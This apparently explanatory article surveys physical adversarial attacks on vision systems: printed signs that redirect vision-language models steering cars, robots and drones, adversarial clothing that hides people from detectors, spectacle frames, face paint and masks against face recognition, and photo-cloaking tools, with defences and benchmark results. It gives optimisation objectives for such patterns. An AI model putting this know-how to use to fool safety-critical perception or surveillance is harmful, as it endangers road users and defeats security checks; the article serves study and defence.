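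These results probably differ from the others because the models were asked different questions. Burbano and colleagues mostly asked the model what a vehicle should do, so the sign could supply the answer. Chang and colleagues gave the model a definite user instruction that conflicted with the sign. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the model's plan moved closer to the sign's goal than to the user's, which is a looser test than requiring one exact answer. The success rate of a printed instruction therefore depends heavily on how the designer frames the task, and the rate for one system is a poor predictor of the rate for another. All the models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable.

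Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences, which suppressed so many legitimate signs that the robot lost much of its usefulness. Their own method separates perception from decision-making and judges how reliable each piece of visible text is before acting on it. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. These results are strong, but they come from a collection of signs that the same team assembled. An exact copy of an official "Road closed" sign would be harder to detect, because nothing in the image shows that it is false. Human drivers have the same difficulty, and a system could resolve it only with information from elsewhere, such as a map or a message from the road authority.

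### From a wrong display to a dangerous manoeuvre

None of the tests on commercial cars measured a change in driving. In the tests by Wang et al. and Ma et al., a person drove while the researchers watched the dashboard or central screen. If the screen fails to show a stop sign, a safety feature has failed, but the driver can still see the real sign and the stickers on it. The danger grows when the driver relies on the display or when the car acts on the reading without the driver's confirmation. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could then cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision.

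The closest evidence for such a manoeuvre comes from simulation. Ma and colleagues ran a simulated self-driving car past a DiffSign poster ten times, and it stopped unnecessarily every time. Older false signs never made it stop, because the car recognised them only at short range, too late to affect its decision. In the landing study by Burbano and colleagues, a simulated drone flew to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when a sign was there and in none when it wasn't. Their percentages for a physical robot car count the model's commands in response to photographs rather than collisions.

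A production car might also compare the camera's reading with a map and reject an implausible sign. Wang and colleagues checked the manuals and websites of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source besides the camera. Zimmer and colleagues expect that even a car with a map will probably brake if it reads 20 km/h where the map lists 80, since the map could be out of date.

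None of these studies reports anyone maliciously using an altered sign or a printed instruction against a vehicle on a public road. The researchers made all the signs themselves and used them in simulators, indoors or in controlled outdoor areas. An attack could still have happened without being recognized, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard has little reason to suspect one, and the poster may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

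## Clothing that hides people from detectors

People are harder than road signs to hide from an object detector, because a sign is flat and rigid, while a person bends, turns and wears fabric that folds. Even so, since 2019 researchers have printed patterns that make detectors miss people, first on a sheet of paper and later on complete outfits.

### From a printed sheet to a whole outfit

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) introduced the first physical patch aimed at person detectors, a printed sheet that someone carries in front of the body. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an earlier, digital-only patch that could be placed anywhere in an image and cut YOLO's mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%.

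Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) summarise the search behind the printed patch in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. In one line, it is

minimise over P the average over x and t of [ maxᵢ sᵢ(x, t(P)) ] + α·TV(P) + β·NPS(P)

Here P is the pattern, x is a photograph of people, and t is a random change of position, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. The program pastes the changed pattern onto each person, and sᵢ is the detector's score for box i in the result. The formula uses only the highest score, because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal somebody. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it keeps the pattern smooth. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and α and β set the weight of the two penalties. Averaging over t is called expectation over transformation, the method used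 to make the 3D-printed turtle.

These random changes move and recolour a flat patch but do not wrinkle it the way a shirt wrinkles when its wearer walks. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) added wrinkles to the search using thin plate splines, which calculate a smooth distortion that moves a set of marked points to new positions. Their T-shirt had a success rate of 57% against YOLOv2 in physical tests and 74% in digital ones. An earlier patch printed on a T-shirt had a success rate of 18%.

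A pattern on the chest also fails when the wearer's back is to the camera. In 2022, Zhanhao Hu and colleagues designed AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that covers the whole outfit, so that any visible part should work. A year later they produced AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage. They searched for this pattern by rendering it on a 3D model of a person from many angles.

Much of the progress since 2019 comes from covering more of the clothing with the adversarial pattern. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new patterns on simulated people, using YOLOv5 as the detector. The 2019 patch hid people 12.6% of the time, about the same as random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the same patch over the shirt and trousers raised this to 62.1%.

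Lighting is another difficulty, because simulations imitate real light badly. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested a printed patch in a room with household objects. YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40 when they changed the colour of the lamp, but 0.14 when they simulated the same change digitally, so the simulation made the patch look much more effective than it was. Light strong enough to overexpose the picture completely cancelled the printed patch's effect.

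### Three outfits tested on people

AdvTiles, published in August 2026, builds camouflage from small tiles. Its search adjusts the shapes on each tile and the tile's position, while keeping the edges of neighbouring tiles compatible. In simulation, the camouflage hid people from YOLOv5 97.5% of the time. Covering the whole outfit with copies of an older patch, AdvReal, achieved 97.2%, so the main gain from AdvTiles is that it looks more like normal clothing.

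For the physical test, Wang, Long and colleagues filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper's main text omits how many people wore the clothes, how far they were from the camera, and which detector processed the video. Distance probably matters a great deal, since the success rate in simulation fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, where random camouflage reached 32.2%.

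Printed camouflage alone should not fool a thermal camera, because ink does not change the heat a body gives off. In May 2026, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues published *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, which describes an attack on detectors that use both visible and thermal cameras. Their outfit combines printed fabric with pieces of aluminium film, which look different from the fabric to a thermal camera. Each spot on the outfit is either print or film, so the researchers had to search for one layout that works against both cameras.

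Five volunteers wore the outfits or various comparison clothes, in groups of two to four, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The team recorded 116 videos and extracted 5,220 pairs of images from them. Three of the detectors combined the two images in each pair at an early, middle or late stage of processing, and two versions of YOLOv11 each used images from one camera. The white-box attack had an average success rate of 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in simulation. Ordinary clothes also hid their wearers in 14.2% of cases, so the design accounted for about 57 percentage points of the attack's success rate.

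Running the visible and thermal cameras separately may be safer than combining their images. YOLOv11 missed the wearer in 61.2% of visible images and 64.4% of thermal ones. If both rates describe the same moments, a system that accepts a detection from either camera would miss the wearer between 26% and 61% of the time, depending on how often both fail at once. In simulation, outfits optimised against a detector that combines the images fooled the separate YOLOv11 detectors at most 1% of the time. But an outfit optimised against all the detector designs together fooled the separate detectors 96.2% of the time, so this protection depends on the attacker not anticipating separate cameras.

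Both of these tests counted single images, although a surveillance camera watches people walk past. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (November 2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed a shirt, trousers and a hat for whole walking sequences. They simulated how the cloth moves and minimised

L_seq = Σₜ wₜ·L(xₜ), with wₜ = exp(γ·L(xₜ)) / Σₖ exp(γ·L(xₖ))

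where L(xₜ) is the detector's score for the person in frame t. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the frames in which the person is easiest to detect. The search therefore concentrates on the moments that would give the wearer away, and γ sets how strongly it does so.

Zhou and colleagues filmed from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres, with the wearer starting 3 metres from the camera. They do not report the number of wearers. They recorded 48 videos of each outfit, each lasting about three seconds. YOLOv3 missed the person in 86.2% of frames, but it missed them throughout the video in only 19 of the 48 (39.6%). If the frames were independent, an 86.2% miss rate would almost never produce the 180 consecutive misses needed to hide someone for a whole video. The misses must therefore cluster, with the wearer undetected throughout some walks and detected repeatedly in others.

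The study also tested the method with parts removed or changed. Without the hat, 12.5% of videos had no detections. Optimising single frames instead of sequences cut the share to 4.2%, and leaving out the cloth simulation cut it to 2.1%, or one video in 48. The study did not test ordinary clothes for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the misses would have happened anyway.

| Outfit | Detectors in the physical test | Wearers and distance | What counted as success | Result |
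|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | The detector misses the person | Above 90% at most angles |
| Visible-thermal clothing | Three that combine both images, plus YOLOv11 on each camera | 5 people, 2 to 15 m | No person box that scores at least 0.6 and matches the person's position | 71.0% on average |
| Walking-sequence clothing | YOLOv3, then four others as a transfer test | Number not stated, starting at 3 m | Score below 0.3, or almost no overlap with the person | 86.2% of frames, 39.6% of whole videos |

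These percentages are not comparable because the studies used different thresholds for counting a person as hidden. Researchers measure how well a detected box matches the true one by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues required a value of 0.5, so a box around only the wearer's legs would count as a miss, even though a guard watching the screen would see that the system had found somebody. Zhou and colleagues required only 0.1, which makes it harder for an attack to succeed.

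### Older patterns on newer detectors

The overlap required for a box to count as a detection can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *VFACamou* (June 2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues tested AdvTexture against Faster R-CNN at several overlap limits. Its success rate was 8.1% when almost any box near the person counted as a detection and 62.2% when the box had to reach an overlap of 0.5. In most of the successes at the 0.5 limit, the detector still found the person but drew the box inaccurately.

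VFACamou is a camouflage outfit designed to hide people from drones. Yan and colleagues compared it with four older patterns. They optimised each pattern against Faster R-CNN and, separately, against YOLOv8, then tested it on simulated people in many poses. The table gives success rates at an overlap limit of 0.1 for those two detectors and for YOLOv9, which was not used to optimise any of the patterns.

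| Pattern | Built on Faster R-CNN: Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Built on YOLOv8: YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch, repeated | 2.7% | 47.8% | 0.1% | 28.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| AdvTexture | 12.1% | 39.4% | 12.2% | 26.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| AdvCaT | 3.6% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| UV-Attack (2025) | 43.3% | 37.0% | 5.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% | 21.9% |
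| VFACamou | 93.0% | 66.1% | 56.3% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

The three oldest patterns rarely fool YOLOv9. The version of AdvTexture built on Faster R-CNN succeeded 12.2% of the time, and the other five results are 0.2% or lower. Poor transfer explains only part of this, because the patterns also do badly on the detectors used to design them. The 2019 patch built on Faster R-CNN fooled that detector 2.7% of the time. It fooled YOLOv8 47.8% of the time, more often than the version built on YOLOv8 did. YOLOv8 may miss many of these simulated people whatever they wear, but the comparison doesn't include plain clothes, which would show whether this is so.

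Other teams obtained very different results from the same patterns. AdvCaT had a success rate of 73.6% in the AdvTiles simulations and 40.8% in Zhou and colleagues', compared with 0.1% to 15.8% in the table above. The detectors, poses and camera angles all differed, and each team that tested AdvCaT was promoting a newer pattern. An outfit's published success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in another team's test.

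VFACamou is also much less effective when the target detector changes. The version built on YOLOv8 fell from 66.9% on that detector to 13.6% on YOLOv9. In the physical test, one person wore the Faster R-CNN version while a drone filmed from varying angles and distances, and the team ran five detectors on the video. Yan and colleagues report that the outfit remained effective, but a test with one wearer gives little evidence of how it would work on other body shapes.

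### Trackers, several cameras and who wears the clothes

None of these teams tested an outfit on a commercial surveillance product. They recorded video with phones, drones and other cameras, then ran publicly available detectors on the footage. Traffic sign attacks did far worse on commercial cars than on research models, but none of these teams made that comparison for clothing, which could do better or worse on commercial products than on the detectors tested.

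Surveillance products usually include a tracker, which can continue a person's path across a short gap in detection, just as a car can remember a stop sign it has already detected. In the three-second walks filmed by Zhou and colleagues, the person was detected at least once in about 60% of walks and missed entirely in 39.6%. If two cameras failed independently, both would miss the person in about 16% of walks. Real cameras would not be fully independent, since they would film the same clothes in the same light. A system that ignores very brief detections to avoid false alarms would also make it easier for the wearer to go undetected.

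To work against a commercial product, an outfit would normally have to succeed as a transfer attack. The physical outfit from Zhou and colleagues had a frame success rate of 84.1% on YOLOv8 but only 62.8% on Deformable DETR, which has a different architecture. These are good transfer results by the standards of the field, but Deformable DETR could still find the wearer in more than a third of frames.

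The same outfit can help a burglar avoid setting off an alarm or keep software from logging a protester's presence at a march. Some designs are also intended for soldiers. Yan and colleagues match their colours to military camouflage and write about shielding personnel from drones, and several of the AdvTiles researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. A detector that resists these patterns will find all of these people more reliably, so whether a defence is welcome depends on who operates the camera. The clothes could also endanger the wearer, because cars use person detectors to avoid pedestrians, and an outfit that works on detectors it was not designed for might hide the wearer from a car.

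### Finding and masking the patch

The most common defence is to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) blurs areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, while Jedi searches for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. Segment and Complete (SAC) and NAPGuard use a second network trained to locate patches. All of these methods rely on the patch differing from the rest of the scene.

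Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted these into 94,000 images. With no defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. NutNet, which flags areas that do not resemble its training images, raised it to 76.5%. PAD reached 76.1% and NAPGuard 75.9%, but PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

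NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector best despite being only average at locating them. Companies selling these defenses should therefore advertise how reliably the detector finds the person afterwards, rather than how many patches their product finds.

Patches that resembled natural pictures were harder to remove, and SAC made no difference against one such attack. These patches were also weaker, since undefended detectors still had an average precision of more than 70%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the defences' training data, which contained too few patches of this kind. Retraining three defences on the new collection improved their results by an average of about 15 percentage points. SAC's result on one type of patch missing from the training set rose from 4.2% to 71.3%.

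The benchmark also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to evade it. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS failed against smoothed patches because it responds only to sharp changes. PAD resisted adaptive attacks well because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to optimise against. Jedi was also fairly robust, because lowering a patch's entropy to evade it also weakens the patch. NutNet performed best against ordinary patches but was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender, an otherwise much weaker defence whose random steps are difficult for an attacker to anticipate.

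Zheng and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark with 30 printed patches at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Most of the defences that had done well in digital tests still worked, but PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. The benchmark did not include clothing, which the researchers left for future work.

Masking works less well against clothing than against a small patch, because covering a shirt and trousers removes nearly everything the detector needs to find the person. Zhang and colleagues first demonstrated the effect of size with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. FNC helped against patches of the usual size but gave no measurable protection when the researchers made the patch's edges 1.5 times as long and adapted the pattern to the defence.

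They then made a single outfit to defeat nine defences on Faster R-CNN. They searched for the design using an undefended detector, one with FNC and one with adversarial training, but none with the other seven defences. Two people wore the outfit and turned in circles while a camera filmed them from 4 metres. The attack succeeded in an image if no box with a score above 0.5 overlapped the person by more than half. It succeeded in at least 64.8% of images against every defence. Against SAC and NAPGuard, it succeeded in 96.1%, the same rate as against the undefended detector, which suggests that those two defences did not recognise the outfit as a patch.

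### Adversarial training against clothing

Adversarial training did best in the same experiment. It cut the success rate of an outfit designed for the undefended detector from 96.1% to 5.5%. This was surprising, because the model had trained on faint noise spread over the image and had never seen a patch. But an outfit designed for the adversarially trained detector succeeded 76.6% of the time. Adversarial training therefore protects well against someone wearing a ready-made pattern, but much less against someone who has studied the system.

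Li, Zhu and colleagues presented a stronger version, *PBCAT*, at ICCV 2025. During training, PBCAT places a patch on about half of the objects, at a random position because a fixed one would reveal where the object was. It divides the patch into 64 squares, keeps the half where changes would most increase the detector's error, and adds faint noise to the whole image. The table compares PBCAT with other methods on Faster R-CNN when the attacker adapts to each defence, using average precision for people (higher is better).

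| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Methods that mask patches fail almost completely against clothing, while PBCAT recovers more than half of the detector's normal performance and loses less than one percentage point on clean images. The faint noise used in training is essential, since a model trained on patches alone scored 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT, hardly better than no defence. Training on larger patches did not solve the problem either, possibly because they hide too much of the object for the model to learn from.

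PBCAT was less consistent on other detectors. It scored 16.8% against AdvTexture on DN-DETR and 26.0% against AdvCaT on FCOS. The only physical evidence is four videos, in which the trained detector found the wearers in most frames. The earlier form of adversarial training kept 30.5% average precision against AdvTexture but only 6.0% against the outfit that Zhang and colleagues designed specifically to defeat it, without trying to make the clothing look natural. PBCAT has not been tested against that kind of pattern, and its 60.2% could fall in the same way.

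### What a certified defence guarantees

An attacker can always try a new pattern against the defences above. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no pattern within stated limits can defeat it, whatever its design. ObjectSeeker, one of the two certified methods in the ICCV benchmark, runs the detector on many copies of the image with different parts blanked out. If the patch is small enough, it is blanked out in at least one copy that still shows part of the person.

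The limits concern the size and number of patches. In the benchmark, ObjectSeeker raised average precision on YOLOv3 from 32.2% to 69.2% against a single patch, and DetectorGuard, the other certified method, reached 68.5%. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, scored 87.4% in the same test. Zheng and colleagues report no results for the certified methods against three patches, because checking every combination of positions quickly requires too much computation. The scores also measure performance against one particular attack, not the share of images for which the proof holds, which a buyer of a certified system would need to know.

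The guarantee from certified methods can currently cover someone holding a small printed card, but not someone wearing a patterned outfit. Any copy of the image that blanks out a patterned shirt, trousers and hat also blanks out most of the wearer, which may leave too little to detect. Li and colleagues also note that certified methods work only for very small changes and take a long time to run.

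## Spectacle frames and photo filters against face matching

Patterned clothing works by keeping a detector from finding the wearer, but a face recognition system can find a face and still return the wrong name. That error can help an intruder get through a door, or keep strangers from identifying someone who wants privacy. Either person can try to cause it by wearing specially designed spectacle frames in front of the camera. People who want privacy can also alter their photos before posting them, so that a company collecting pictures from the web stores a false record of their faces.

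### Printed spectacle frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured spectacle frames that made face recognition networks misidentify the wearer. They pursued both dodging, in which the wearer avoids recognition by being identified as anyone else, and impersonation, in which the wearer passes as one chosen person. Impersonation is usually harder because only one identity counts as success.

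When the researchers let their program alter a whole face in a digital image, both attacks worked every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern, however, introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would swamp such a faint change. They therefore confined the pattern to a pair of glasses, which cover about 6.5% of the image, and allowed much larger changes there. For impersonation, the program solves

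minimise over r [ Σ L(f(x + r), c) over all x in X ] + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

Here X is a set of photos of the wearer, r is the colouring of the frames, and L is a loss that is low when the network f gives the target's name, c. For dodging, the program instead maximises the loss for the wearer's own name. TV is the smoothness penalty later used in the search for the 2019 patch against person detectors, and NPS is the printability penalty. For each pixel, NPS multiplies together the distances between its colour and 30 printable colours, so a pixel that matches any of the 30 scores zero. At each step the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the face. A printed set cost about 22 US cents and fitted over the front of a real pair.

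Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, where they stood at a fixed distance from the camera and kept a neutral expression. The team took 30 to 50 photos of each wearer per session. The attacks were white-box, against two networks that the team had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The last column of the table counts only photos in which the network's probability for the target passed a threshold, 0.85 for the 10-person network and 0.90 for the 143-person network.

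| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with the ordinary frames and needed a larger pair covering 10% of the image. C was the only wearer with glasses in that network's training photos, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C. Impersonation success depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target. A success rate of one in six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the threshold stopped both of those attacks completely. Three wearers and six pairings are too few to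 show much about how often a stranger could pass as a given person.

The team also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, without access to its model. All four impersonations succeeded, each taking an average of between 25 and 134 queries. But the researchers had enrolled only ten people, and they drew the glasses onto digital images and did not test a printed pair.

Adversarial training gave little protection against the frames. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), digital versions of the same frames reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks that recognized ten people to below 40% when the attack ran long enough.

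### Similarity scores instead of names

These networks choose from a fixed list of people. The probabilities they assign add up to 1, so lowering the wearer's probability raises somebody else's, and even a stranger is identified as someone on the list unless a threshold prevents it. In systems that compare embeddings, by contrast, a face can match nobody, and an attacker can target a person who was not in the network's training data, provided that person has a template in the system.

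Let f(x + r) be the embedding of the attacker's altered face, s the attacker's own template, t the target's template and τ the match threshold. The two goals become

dodging: minimise over r cos(f(x + r), s) until it is below τ

impersonation: maximise over r cos(f(x + r), t) until it is at least τ

Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.45, and Anna's unaltered face scores 0.70 against her own template and 0.05 against Ben's. A pair of frames that lowers her score against her own template to 0.40 lets her avoid recognition, even if her score against Ben's rises only to 0.15. To pass as Ben, she has to raise her score against his template to 0.45.

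If the operator raises the threshold to 0.60, Anna needs an increase of 0.55 to pass as Ben, but only a drop of just over 0.10 to avoid recognition. A strict threshold that protects a bank account would therefore make it easier to evade a watchlist. Dodging is harder when the software lists the closest faces without applying a threshold, as some police searches do. Anna's score of 0.40 could still put her at the top of that list, and it would have to fall below the scores of strangers for her to disappear from it.

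An attacker without access to the system also has to guess the architecture of the network that computes the embeddings. *FACESEC*, a study of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing the training data.

### Forehead patches, face paint and masks

A recent dodging attack needs only similarity scores. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch designed by querying an ArcFace model. The program starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random soft-edged blobs at a time, and keeps the one that most reduces the wearer's similarity to their own photos. The search takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries. 10,000 queries would take nearly an hour at three a second, about the limit of the cheapest paid plan for Face++,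 and more than eight hours at 20 a minute, the limit of Microsoft's free tier.

Ten people wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which the search had not used, did so in 92% to 99%. Attacks usually weaken when transferred to another model, but the digital tests suggest why this one worked better on FaceNet. Covering the forehead with a piece of a stranger's forehead fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time but ArcFace only 5.7%, while the optimised patch fooled FaceNet 86.4% of the time and ArcFace 80.7%. FaceNet appears prone to errors when anything unfamiliar is on the forehead, so the pattern itself explains only part of the patch's success there. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test a commercial matcher.

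Face paint is easier to apply than a printed accessory. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues optimised stripes and chevrons that anyone could copy. Protesters were among the intended users, and painting a face took five to ten minutes. The researchers first used an image generator to add the patterns to photos, and the most effective pattern cut the average accuracy of ten recognition models to 26.2%. When painted on 20 volunteers, the same pattern cut accuracy only from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern left it at 94.9%. Two FaceNet models recognised the painted volunteers about half the time, but five of the ten stayed above 90% accuracy.

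Several volunteers said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because phones use a strict threshold, which would make dodging easier, as it does for Anna. The evidence is anecdotal, since the paper gives no count and no comparison with random paint. Impersonation with make-up takes more preparation. ImU, an earlier method that designs lipstick for this purpose, needs photos of both people and a new search for each user. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which generates impersonation images digitally, states that consistently high success across different models is still difficult to achieve.

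Copying the victim's face has worked well against commercial devices, without any optimised pattern. In *UiAs* (2026), participants wore detailed 3D masks of an enrolled user in front of 12 models of phone and tablet from four manufacturers. Over 30 attempts per device, the masks unlocked the devices 64.17% of the time on average, with rates for individual devices ranging from 36.67% to 83.33%. Flat copies failed on every device, so an attacker using this kind of presentation attack would need to reproduce the shape of the victim's face as well as its appearance.

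Some attacks combine a physical mask with an optimised pattern. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes AT3D, a 3D-printed mesh worn on the face, which got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. The survey calls it a central challenge to design wearable accessories that fool unknown commercial systems without querying them. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), the attacker displays a dodging patch on a phone screen, which avoids the colour errors of printing. The patch worked better than earlier attacks when tested on commercial services and a real camera.

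*Ghost Attack* (October 2026) overlays the target's features on the attacker's face without a mask or make-up. It uses Pepper's ghost, a theatre illusion in which glass reflects an image into the viewer's line of sight. The faces blend between the attacker and the camera, so the attacker needs no access to the software. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models and could evade liveness and morph checks at the same time, but these results do not show how it would perform on a commercial product.

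### Photos altered before posting

People can't control the pictures that a street camera takes of them, but they can control the photos they post. A face search company collects such photos and compares later pictures with them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed adding a faint change, which they call a cloak, to every photo before posting it. The program solves

minimise over δ Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

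Here Φ is a network that computes embeddings, x is the user's photo, and x_T is a photo of somebody whose face the network places far from the user's. Dist is the distance between embeddings, and |δ|, which is limited to ρ, measures how visible the change is. A company's model trained on the cloaked photos learns to associate the user's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. An unaltered photo of the user then has an embedding outside that region, close to another person's photos.

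Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes gave more than 95% protection in laboratory tests. A stronger version, built with an adversarially trained network, gave 100% protection against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Ordinary cloaks gave 100% protection on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++. The commercial tests trained each service on 50 cloaked photos of one co-author, then tested it on 32 unaltered ones. The changes could also be more visible than intended. *Oriole* (2021) applied Fawkes to high-resolution photos and found wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots on a boy's face.

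A company may not train on a user's photos at all. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, pointed out that large systems usually rely on a ready-made network to compare new photos with a gallery of known people. Their tool therefore pushes the embedding of each posted photo away from its original position:

maximise over x′ (1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

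The sum runs over n surrogate networks fᵢ, where x is the original photo and x′ the altered one. A finds and aligns the face, as a real system would, and G blurs the photo so that the change still works after smoothing. LPIPS estimates how different the two photos look to a person, and α sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The change worked much better against other networks when the researchers built it on several surrogates. When they used one 50-layer network, that network found the right person among its 50 closest matches only 0.4% of the time, but another network still did so 53.0% of the time. With four surrogates, the rate was between 2.4% and 4.2% on four networks not used to build the change.

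For the commercial test, Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photos of 100 of 530 celebrities and, on Amazon's service, added a million photos of other people. The table shows how often the services identified a protected person from an unaltered photo, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Service and test | Posted photos unaltered | Posted photos altered by Fawkes | Posted photos altered by LowKey |
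|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters most for a police search that returns a long list of candidates. Fawkes made almost no difference in that row. LowKey protected nearly everyone, but only against the models the two companies were running at the time.

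### A photo stays the same while the recogniser changes

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that photo filters can't provide lasting privacy because the person posting the photo has to act first. Once a company has copied the photo, its owner can't change the perturbation, but the company can change its model as often as it likes. Faces also change slowly, so photos collected today remain useful for years. Someone wearing printed frames, by contrast, can design a new pair after the operator has installed a model.

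The company can exploit this by adapting its model. Fawkes and LowKey are public tools, so anyone can run them on public photos and train a network to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this without inspecting how the tools worked. On a standard network, the tools had raised the error rate for protected users from 8% to between 55% and 77%. After this training, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the people altering their photos can't respond with a new pattern. A separate network detected altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tools could draw attention to someone.

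A company that knows nothing about the tools can still defeat them by waiting for better models. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the network it was built against. An updated version caused a 100% error rate on the new network it was built against and also worked on several older networks, but it failed on MagFace, a face recognition model published in 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

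Switching to a better tool does not restore a user's protection. When a user had protected half of their photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, a network vulnerable to the new version still had an error rate of only 6%. One unaltered photo among the protected ones also broke the protection, because a system that looks for the closest stored face can find a match from a single accurate embedding. Shan and colleagues had reported more than 80% protection with half of the photos unaltered, but only with a decoy identity, and they warned that users rarely control every picture of themselves. A company can also collect only photos posted before these tools existed.

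The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photos and protected one user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also knew of no commercial system built on CLIP. These limits affect how quickly a given tool would fail, but not the order of events. A tool that altered each user's photos in a different, secret way might resist adaptive training, but nobody had built one, and it would still have to work against future models. The researchers therefore favour laws restricting face recognition over technical protection.

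### What newer protection tools have shown

Later tests on commercial services mostly support that prediction. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared original photos with versions altered by Fawkes and two later tools, OPOM and AMT-GAN. Most pairs still scored above the match thresholds of Amazon (80%) and Face++ (74%). AMT-GAN, which adds synthetic make-up instead of pixel noise, protected best of the three. Saving the photos as high-quality JPEG files, much as a social network might, noticeably weakened Fawkes and OPOM.

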